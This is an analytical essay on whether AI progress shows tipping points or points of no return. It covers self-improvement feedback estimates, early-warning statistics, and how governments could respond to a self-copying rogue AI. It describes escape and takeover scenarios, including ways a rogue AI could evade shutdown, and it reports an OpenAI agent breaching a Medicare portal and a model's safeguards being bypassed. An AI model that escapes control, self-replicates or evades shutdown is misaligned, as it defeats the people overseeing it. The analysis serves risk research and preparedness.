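A self-reinforcing process can still be stopped, as when a fire brigade puts out a fire. It is unstoppable only if it grows faster than people can fight it. Some models and scenarios of AI leave out any attempt to stop the process, so they can't show that such an attempt would fail. Jedlička cites a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity, on the assumption that nothing except limited resources gets in its way. Another scenario that Jedlička criticises, by Krook, has human autonomy going into "slow and irrevocable decline" while nobody challenges the AI systems.

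The inference from persistence to irreversibility is harder to dismiss for AI than for lakes. People have often won back property and rights that states took from them. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst of these states relied on human beings, which gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Past recoveries therefore depended on states needing people. AI might remove that need, so those recoveries are less reassuring than they seem.

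How far this repairs the inference depends on how much people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Absolutely disempowered people may well have no response left, but relatively disempowered people still have money and votes, so the claim that they can't reverse the change needs a separate argument, such as the one about responses that backfire.

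An event can decide the future without seeming important at the time. An example might be a contract that puts an AI system in charge of an army, signed years before the system disobeys an order. Expecting a visible jump therefore confuses "decisive" with "abrupt". Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history, the point where we failed, and builds a hypothesis about "abrupt large-scale events" on it. This reading has some basis, because Ord does have a single event in mind.

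In relative disempowerment, the economy grows and most people feel prosperous while they lose control of it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a worker who watched only wages would see good news for years. Treating a tipping point and a point of no return as the same thing does the most harm when people reason that it can't be too late because nothing dramatic has happened.

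Altman writes that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve", and expects living through it to be manageable. Smoothness alone doesn't make it manageable. In the brake example, the hazard rose by exactly one unit a month, and people still ran out of time in month 42. Altman also argues that people can adapt to almost anything, as they did after the industrial revolution. This is a claim about the response, but whether it is reassuring depends on how fast people adapt. If AI's effects doubled every year and society took five years to adjust to a given level, people would always be living with effects 32 times as large as those they had adjusted to.

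In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known case for expecting gradual change, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument is more careful than simply extending a smooth curve because it gives a cause for the slowness. That cause is largely human decisions, each of which is a chance to act differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They also call for institutional reform and a more resilient society, so they evidently don't think slowness is enough to keep people safe.

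Kulveit and colleagues mostly avoid the faulty inference, but they still need to compare how quickly AI is adopted with how quickly societies can respond. The habits that make organisations slow to adopt AI may also make governments slow to regulate it. If adoption takes 20 years and effective regulation takes 25, regulation still comes too late. Adoption is also a real choice only for those who can withstand the consequences of refusing. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace the firms and states that hold back, which would leave them little say in how fast everyone else goes.

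## What evidence would show a tipping point in AI

Ecologists can support the claim that a lake has a tipping point by measuring how murky the water is and how many nutrients run into it, identifying the feedbacks that keep it murky, and comparing clear and murky lakes with the same nutrient supply. The best evidence is hysteresis, which they can look for by bringing the nutrients back to the level at which the lake tipped and seeing whether the water stays murky.

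Showing a tipping point in AI would require the same kinds of evidence. The table uses the most developed candidate as its example, the idea that AI systems doing AI research will set off self-reinforcing progress.

| What the claim needs | In a lake | In AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measured state | How murky the water is | How capable the best AI is, or how fast it improves |
| A control parameter | Nutrient supply | How much AI contributes to research |
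| A loop gain above 1 | Murk causes at least as much further murk | A gain in capability causes at least as large a further gain |
| A second state that persists | Murky water | Fast progress that continues with no further push |
| Hysteresis | The water stays murky when nutrients fall back to the threshold | Progress stays fast when AI's contribution falls back to the threshold |

At the end of 2026, researchers had several measures of the state, rough estimates of the gain, and hardly anything on the last two rows.

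### Warning signs and false alarms

Loop gains are hard to measure, so researchers often look for indirect signs that a system is losing stability. The best known is *critical slowing down*, in which a system near a bifurcation recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the lake equation, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the fold.

The weather disturbs the lake all the time, so nobody has to do it on purpose. If the lake recovers slowly, the effects of one storm are still there when the next one arrives. Successive measurements then resemble each other more, so their *autocorrelation* rises towards 1. The effects of the storms also add up, so the measurements spread out more and their variance rises. Statistical signs like these are called *early-warning signals*.

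| Nutrients | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation of measurements one time unit apart | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The signals work less well in real systems than in mathematical models. Abrams and colleagues list several problems found in empirical studies, including that a signal may be detectable only for a short time and hard to tell from noise. They add that critical slowing down doesn't precede noise-induced or rate-induced tipping. If one enormous storm tips a lake at 0.2, there is no warning, because the lake's recovery rate never changed.

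Some of the apparent successes of early warning signals come from how researchers chose their cases. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that tipped by chance, with no bifurcation approaching. The runs that collapsed tended to show warning signals anyway. A system that tips by chance has usually been pushed in the same direction several times, and these pushes look like slow recovery. Someone who studies only historical collapses will therefore find apparent warnings before many of them, even where no real warning was possible.

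Predicting a date is even harder. Suppose the autocorrelation of an ocean current rose from 0.5 to 0.7 over a century. At that rate, it would reach 1 in another 150 years. If the true rise was 0.1, it would take 300 years, and if it was 0.3, it would take 100. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined predictions of this kind for the Atlantic circulation and other parts of the climate, and concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping dates from historical data.

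A tipping point would be harder to detect in AI progress than in the climate, partly because the records are so short. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, contains one of the most informative records, and it covers 13 models. With 13 measurements, the usual margin of error on an autocorrelation is roughly 0.55 either way, so an estimate of 0.4 would be compatible with both the first and the last row of the table.

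AI capability also has no stable level to return to, because it keeps rising. Researchers would have to subtract the trend before looking for slow recovery, and if they chose the wrong curve, the errors would last for several measurements and look like the autocorrelation that slow recovery produces.

People also react to the measurements. Pachocki's record shows *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first main stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would then put more effort into reinforcement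 learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. The loss curve would flatten because of the agreement, whether or not AI progress had become more stable.

### Returns to AI research

Instead of looking for warning signals, researchers can estimate the feedback itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates it for a future in which AI does all AI research and the number of computers stays fixed. A *software intelligence explosion* would be AI progress that keeps getting faster through better software alone.

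Their central quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (It has nothing to do with the r in the lake equation.) If W is the total effort and S is the level of software, then S = W^r in suitable units. When AI does the research, better software means more research per day, so

dW/dt = S = W^r

Each doubling of software multiplies the total effort needed by 2^(1/r), but it also doubles the workforce. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by 2^(1/r − 1), which is less than 1 when r is more than 1.

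| r | How long each doubling takes, if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 days |
| 1 | 30 days every time |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 days |

If r stayed at 3, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 81 days. This can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches its physical limits. Forethought's researchers see no reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate the research.

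Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, algorithms for large problems have typically become 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 per cent, so r would be about 4.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
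| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably between 0.8 and 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software, partly because these figures leave out new capabilities, which are more useful than doing the same task more cheaply. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments. Allowing for fixed hardware lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, which puts the threshold well inside the range.

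Whether limited computing power would stop the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They co-wrote a later paper that calls the findings inconclusive.

Forethought calls r = 1 a "tipping-point condition", but it differs from a lake's tipping point. A clear lake below its threshold returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Software with r at 0.7 keeps improving at a slowing pace, about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling takes a month. The threshold separates slowing progress from accelerating progress, and neither is a resting state. It is a tipping point only if we treat the speed of progress as the state, and someone would still have to show that high speed persists.

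### How strong the loop was in 2026

The parameter r describes a loop that AI runs by itself, but in 2026 people still did much of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a condition for that mixed case. AI progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

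- how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort
- how strongly research effort increases in response to AI capability
- how strongly capability increases in response to better algorithms

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which they do if each point adds roughly 15 per cent.

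Nobody had measured how much each point adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was unclear, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so the loop was adding to progress but not sustaining its own acceleration. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the real gain per point lower.

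Other inputs could shift the result in the opposite direction. The same paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the result is sensitive to which one we use.

| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Loop gain, with everything else unchanged |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, for the largest models) | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 0.64 |
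| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 1.18 |

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average is still 9 per cent a point, but the last 4 added 19 per cent each, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note on the paper, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) lists possible bottlenecks, such as data and computing power, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

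The estimate of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that AI research had not passed the threshold by mid-2026, and better evidence that the gain was close enough to 1 to be worth measuring properly. Companies could help by publishing the share of their research budgets spent on running AI systems, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. Companies could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

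### Fast progress is not enough

A self-sustaining loop and fast progress can each occur without the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows this with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If an improvement could make research 12 per cent more productive, half of the gain survives, and further progress becomes 5 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.2, and improvements compound because it is above 1.

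Doubling a company's budget can speed up research without changing any of these quantities, so progress can be fast even if the reproduction number is below 1. Growth can also be slow when the number is above 1. If it is 1.05 and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, the effect of that improvement needs at least seven years to double. In the early years, such growth would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

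Measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, but the number for the pair is 1.1, so progress compounds across the two although neither could sustain it alone. Burtsev notes that nobody has direct estimates of the main quantities in the model.

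*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to Pachocki's record of the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

AI's growing role in research could explain this, but so could a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the website LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, which seems fair, since it relies on events that were already public.

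If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out, whereas a loop with a gain above 1 should make the curve steeper and steeper. A straight line after February, however steep, doesn't show this acceleration. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right. Other companies' records would also help, because a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't speed up its competitors. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which makes such a comparison possible.

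Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two capability indices stayed on trend when the loss did not. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

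Measures also disagreed about an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that progress sped up on three measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anyone who claims that AI progress has tipped therefore has to specify which measure tipped and explain why the others didn't.

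More direct evidence comes from AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are good evidence that the feedback exists, but they don't measure its gain, because a company can use far more AI without getting proportionately better research.

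A measured speed-up in capability would be better evidence of a tipping point. But METR (2026), in a note on measuring AI agents' skill at optimisation, calls this a lagging metric because it appears only once a more capable model exists. Researchers also have to subtract the contributions of human work and extra computing power before they can attribute the rest to AI.

### Would fast progress persist?

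An AI research loop stops when somebody switches off its computers. This might seem to show that it lacks persistence, but the test is too severe, because a murky lake also clears if people intervene hard enough. (Whether anyone could switch the computers off is a question about the point of no return.)

A fairer test would restore the conditions from just before the acceleration and leave everything running. A company could give its researchers only the AI tools they had at that time and measure the speed of progress. If progress fell back to its old pace, there would be no second persistent state, and the loop's speed would depend on current conditions. This seems the likelier result if the speed-up comes only from better tools.

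The *level* of capability would not fall back, because the company would still have its algorithms and trained models. But knowledge usually lasts with or without a tipping point, so this would not be evidence of one. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and drops below it well before AI reaches broad human-level ability. AI still reaches that level after 13 years instead of 24, because the temporary amplification leaves a lasting lead.

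Revenue from AI could produce real hysteresis. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers, which make AI more capable. If AI's contribution to research then fell back to its old level, the data centres would remain, and progress might stay faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but leave the question of its strength to future work.

### Catastrophe theory and sudden changes in training

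Other claims about tipping points in AI have less support. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps between states, to extreme harms from AI. In its model, harm is zero while a control parameter α stays below a threshold, and the system jumps to a harmful state once α passes it. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme harm is therefore almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

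The paper uses no AI data and leaves open what α would be, suggesting computing power or the strength of an attack, among other things. Its working example also violates an assumption of its theorem, that the jump becomes infinitely large as α falls to the threshold. In the example, the energy function is x³ − αx, the threshold is zero, and the stable state is at √(α/3). The jump is only 0.1 when α is 0.03, and reaches 1 when α is 3, so barely crossing the threshold does hardly any harm. Below the threshold, where the safe state should be, the example has no stable state.

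If harm occurs only past a threshold, severe harm can't be more likely than crossing that threshold. This limit is useful, but it follows from the definitions and doesn't show that such a threshold exists.

Researchers have observed sudden changes inside individual models. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations too. In 2025, researchers reported that this can happen abruptly partway through the training. They can easily measure the model's state as the share of its answers that are harmful, and they can repeat the training as often as they like. They can also test for hysteresis by switching to harmless training data and counting how many steps the model takes to recover.

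But this threshold occurs in the training of one model, and a company that notices the change can go back to a copy saved before it happened. An economy that had come to depend on such models couldn't be restored this way, and its response would depend on feedbacks between people, firms and governments that don't occur in a training run.

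## What evidence would show a point of no return

Evidence about AI systems alone can't show that it is too late to control them, because that also depends on what people can do. Anyone who claims that it is too late needs:

- a named group, such as the US government
- a named outcome, such as removing an AI system that is copying itself across the internet
- an inventory of the actions the group could take
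- the response time of each action and its chance of success
- a forecast of how all of these will change

An engineering method for analysing accidents can help with the inventory. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the work of a controller that keeps a process within limits, and they look for faults at each step of that work. For AI, this means asking whether overseers would learn of a problem, understand it, choose a response and be able to carry it out. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method suits AI far more capable than people.

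The chances of success can't be added up. Suppose a group has three possible responses, with chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 per cent, so the group has roughly an even chance of success. But if all three need the cooperation of foreign companies, and the weaker two work only when the best one does, the group's chance is 30 per cent even if it tries all three. It is also 30 per cent if the group has three months left, each response takes two months, and it can only try one at a time.

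### Why failures prove less than successes

It is too late only if no action the group could take would work, including actions nobody has thought of. A successful intervention therefore shows that it was not too late for that group at that time, while a failed one shows only that a particular attempt didn't work. An option that nobody has tried gives no evidence either way.

Failed attempts are still some evidence that it is too late. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is too late, and that otherwise each attempt would have a 30 per cent chance of working. After three independent failures, the observer should raise the chance that it is too late to about 74 per cent. If all three attempts failed for the same reason, such as a missing legal power, they count as only one failure, and the chance is about 59 per cent.

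Successes are also limited as evidence. A paddler who gets back to the jetty from 150 metres downstream hasn't shown that anyone could do so from 250 metres. A hazard that ends after an intervention might have ended without it. And nobody would be left to record an outcome like human extinction, so a perfect record of survival is less reassuring than it seems.

One good way to show that it is too late, without listing every action, is to find a slow step that all of a group's options depend on. If the harm will be complete before that step is, every option fails. For example, a government that won't hear of a problem for 90 days can't prevent a harm that will be complete in 60. This argument needs good estimates of only two times, how long the step takes and how long the harm takes, but it applies only to that government, and someone who hears sooner may still be able to act.

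### Preventing the danger

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 describe untried responses. The one that would take effect earliest is to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and put every large cluster of AI chips under inspection.

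Their timetable is very close to a calculation of points of no return. For each cluster size, they compare how soon inspectors would find the cluster with how soon it could reach the training cap. They measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column below adds the case where the agreement starts a year later and algorithms have meanwhile become three times as efficient, the historical yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

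| Chips in the cluster | Inspectors monitor it by | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach the same capability a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 0.4 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | 3.9 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 39 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days | 244 days |

In the original timetable, inspectors arrive just before a cluster of each size could finish a forbidden run. A year later they arrive too late in every row. Lowering the cap wouldn't fix this, because a cluster would then reach the cap sooner. Inspectors would have to work three times as fast, or states would have to find more of the chips beforehand. (A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the cap in under three hours, so the plan already relies on states knowing where the biggest ones are.)

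These are not deadlines for preventing superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so a cluster that inspectors miss may still produce nothing harmful. But the table shows how delay can make an option unavailable even when the plan and the people carrying it out stay the same.

The timetable also starts on the day the agreement takes effect, after the persuading and negotiating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The plan could also be defeated by secret state projects, a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper, or a country that leaves the agreement and builds superintelligence before others can intervene. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in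 about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

An organisation can immediately limit what its AI systems are allowed to do, without a treaty. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that anyone deploying an AI system give it only the access and permissions it needs for its task. For example, a system that reads social media posts may not need permission to publish them. Over time, though, the limits might fail because they make AI less useful, or because a more capable AI persuades people to relax them or finds a way round them.

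Stix and colleagues expect these pressures to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They don't know when society will enter this state. Entering it wouldn't be a point of no return, since they think good safeguards could hold off a loss of control, perhaps indefinitely. But they consider it implausible that society would avoid one forever.

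Their report also illustrates how hard it is to measure whether people could still intervene. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios detailed enough to graph by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Persistence is what matters for a point of no return, but they estimated both measures from the same figure for economic damage, so the graph can't show a harm that is large but easy to stop, or small but hard to stop.

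### Responding after an escape

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five steps for recovering after an AI system gets out of control: detecting the problem, verifying it, containing the system, neutralising it and repairing the damage. Containing the system means cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. People would have to neutralise the system before turning these back on, because otherwise a dormant copy on somebody's laptop could start again.

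Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". In this account, preparation can move the boundary between them. For example, if power stations have shutdown switches that only a person on site can operate, an AI can't disable those switches remotely, and a case that would have been "impossible" becomes "extremely costly" instead. Some options also expire quickly. A capable system that has just escaped may at first depend on computers that people can identify and shut down, but this option is gone once the system has spread to many others.

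*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

| Option | What it requires | How long it takes | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Unknown, because the atmosphere must recover between explosions | Shielded buildings, backup copies, nuclear retaliation |
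| Withdrawing the internet's main routes | Control of nearly all the biggest network operators, most of them probably foreign | Possibly very little, once the government has control | The AI finds routes through smaller networks |
| Shutting down the root servers, on which the translation of website names into numerical addresses depends | Control of 12 organisations, 9 of them based in the United States | About a day, because other servers keep copies | The AI uses numerical addresses |
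| Unplugging exchanges and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Too long in a crisis, for the whole internet | Satellites, private cables and other spare connections |
| Releasing AI programs that hunt the rogue AI | Programs that can beat it and still obey people | Unknown, because the idea is speculative | The rogue AI wins, or people lose control of the hunters too |

None of these looks reliable. Shutting down the internet would also do enormous harm, and it would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

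Vermeer's study is good evidence against a few drastic options for stopping an AI that has spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that such an AI can't be stopped. Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that needs lengthy coordination with other countries. Vermeer also points out that governments could use options that are otherwise too slow if they had planned together before the crisis.

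### What governments and companies have done

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released only days before. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, late the same day according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations the government had approved.

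This is the best evidence so far that a government can act quickly against a leading AI model. Officials used an existing legal power, and the public lost access within hours. They were also willing to impose a sudden loss on a major American company, which counts against the view that nobody would still be willing to shut a model down. The models returned 19 days later, but the government kept restrictions on the more powerful one, so their return doesn't show that officials had lost this willingness.

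But the conditions were about as easy as they could be. The models ran on computers whose operators were known, the company obeyed, and the products were only a few days old, so nobody depended on them yet. The order also cut off public access to the models but didn't destroy them, so it wouldn't have removed a danger from something a model was doing inside Anthropic. The case shows that public access could be cut off in June 2026, but very little about whether anyone could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere or that hospitals and banks couldn't do without.

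OpenAI's experience with an older model, GPT-4o, is better evidence of whether a company is willing to withdraw a model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company was clearly able to withdraw a popular model, but it reversed the decision because customers were attached to the model. This shows that attachment to a particular model can quickly create opposition. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have given in if it had thought the model was about to cause a disaster, since keeping GPT-4o was mostly a commercial question.

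A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. For about three months, the Australian government couldn't initiate a response, though someone who already knew of the breach may have been able to. How quickly a government learns of an incident depends on whether companies tell it, as well as on how good anyone is at detecting one. A government might learn of a more destructive incident much sooner, because its own systems would stop working, or later, if the AI were better at hiding.

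Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict AI models' access to the EU market, as reported in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Having this power doesn't show that the Commission would be willing to use it, or how long it would take to do so. A model banned from sale in Europe can still run in California, so the power is much better suited to protecting European customers than to stopping a dangerous system.

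### Adding up the delays

Suppose an AI system has begun to copy itself onto other people's computers. There are 100 copies when someone could first detect it, and a government can remove them all as long as there are no more than 10,000. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the copies double every T days, then after N days there are

100 × 2^(N/T)

A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the government must finish within 6.6 × T days. The table compares three governments. In the first row, detection is slow, taking about as long as the delay in the Medicare case, and enforcement is about as fast as the June order.

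| Detection + decision + enforcement | Total | Copies by then, if they double every 30 days | Copies by then, if they double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 5 + 1 days | 96 days | 920 | 1.3 million |
| 3 + 5 + 1 days | 9 days | 120 | 240 |
| 3 + 60 + 10 days (the government needs other countries to agree) | 73 days | 540 | 140,000 |

All three governments succeed if the copies double every month. If they double every week, the number passes 10,000 on day 46, and only the second government succeeds. A government that needs six days to decide and enforce must hear the news by day 40. The first government hears it on day 90, which would be far too late even if it could decide and enforce instantly.

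If the first government could remove a million copies instead of 10,000, it would have only 46 more days to act, which would still leave it slightly too late. Hearing the news 50 days earlier would be enough by itself. When a hazard grows exponentially, a hundredfold increase in capacity extends the deadline by only a fixed number of days.

A hazard might not keep doubling, because the copies could run out of suitable computers or the computers' owners could notice them. The three delays can also overlap, as when officials prepare an order before they have confirmed the facts. The calculation is most useful for finding which delay matters most, which is detection for the first government and the decision for the third.

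### What nobody has measured

There is hardly any data on how quickly states could coordinate. Every example of fast action above involved one government or one company. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the US National Security Council after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies establishing who was responsible for the attack as a key need, because the answer shapes how the United States would deal with other countries. Organisers could learn more by running such exercises with officials from several countries and timing how long they take to agree on the facts and then on a shutdown. Officials might agree faster in a real emergency than in an exercise, or more slowly if they suspected that another country was using the emergency as a pretext.

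It is also unclear how many copies of capable models are outside their developers' control. Anyone can download some models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which Scher and colleagues described as near the frontier in 2025. An order like the one in June 2026 can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Stolen copies would be even harder to count. Even hardware is difficult to track, though it is much easier to find than a file. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

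Economic dependence may be the most important gap, because it affects both whether people could shut AI systems down and whether they would want to. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. To find out whether it would be, hospitals, banks and power companies could switch off their AI systems for a day and record what stopped working, how long staff took to restore it by hand, and which tasks nobody remembered how to do. Repeating the test every year would also show whether a shutdown was becoming less feasible, and how fast.

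## Whether the distinction changes what to do

A practical reader may find the distinction pedantic, because taking care and starting early seems sensible whether AI is approaching a tipping point or a point of no return.

This is right for some precautions, such as slowing down, which helps with both thresholds. If the hazard in the brake example rose by half a unit a month instead of one, it would reach 60 after 120 months, and the deadline for starting the 18-month brake would move from month 42 to month 102. Slower change also makes rate-induced tipping less likely.

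But people with limited money and time have to choose between precautions, and the choice depends on which threshold they suspect.

| | Suspected tipping point | Suspected point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out | How strong the feedbacks are | How long each response takes, and who can authorise it |
| What to pay for | A margin below the threshold, and slower change | Faster responses, and spare options in case one fails |
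| When to act | Before the margin runs out | While the response still has time to work, even if nothing looks wrong |

The advice can also conflict. Suppose hospitals rely on an AI system that may be unsafe. Someone worried about missing a deadline for removing it will want to switch it off this week, while someone worried that hospitals could cope only with a gradual withdrawal will want to phase it out over a year. Calling for caution doesn't settle which of them is right.

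### Waiting too long and giving up too soon

Suppose a system follows Li and colleagues' equation with λ = 1 and V = 0.001, each unit of time is a month, and a countermeasure takes 40 months to work. The operators start watching 50 months before the bifurcation and plan to act when small disturbances take twice as long to die away as they did at the start. This happens about 9 months before the bifurcation. But they needed to act at least 16.6 months before it, so the alarm comes more than seven months too late, even though it works as designed.

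A more sensitive alarm, set to go off when recovery is 25 per cent slower, would sound about 31 months before the bifurcation and leave time to act, but it would also produce more false alarms. To choose the setting, the operators need to know how long their countermeasure takes, which they can't learn from the signal. If the danger were a steadily rising hazard like the one in the brake example, there would be no slowing of recovery to detect.

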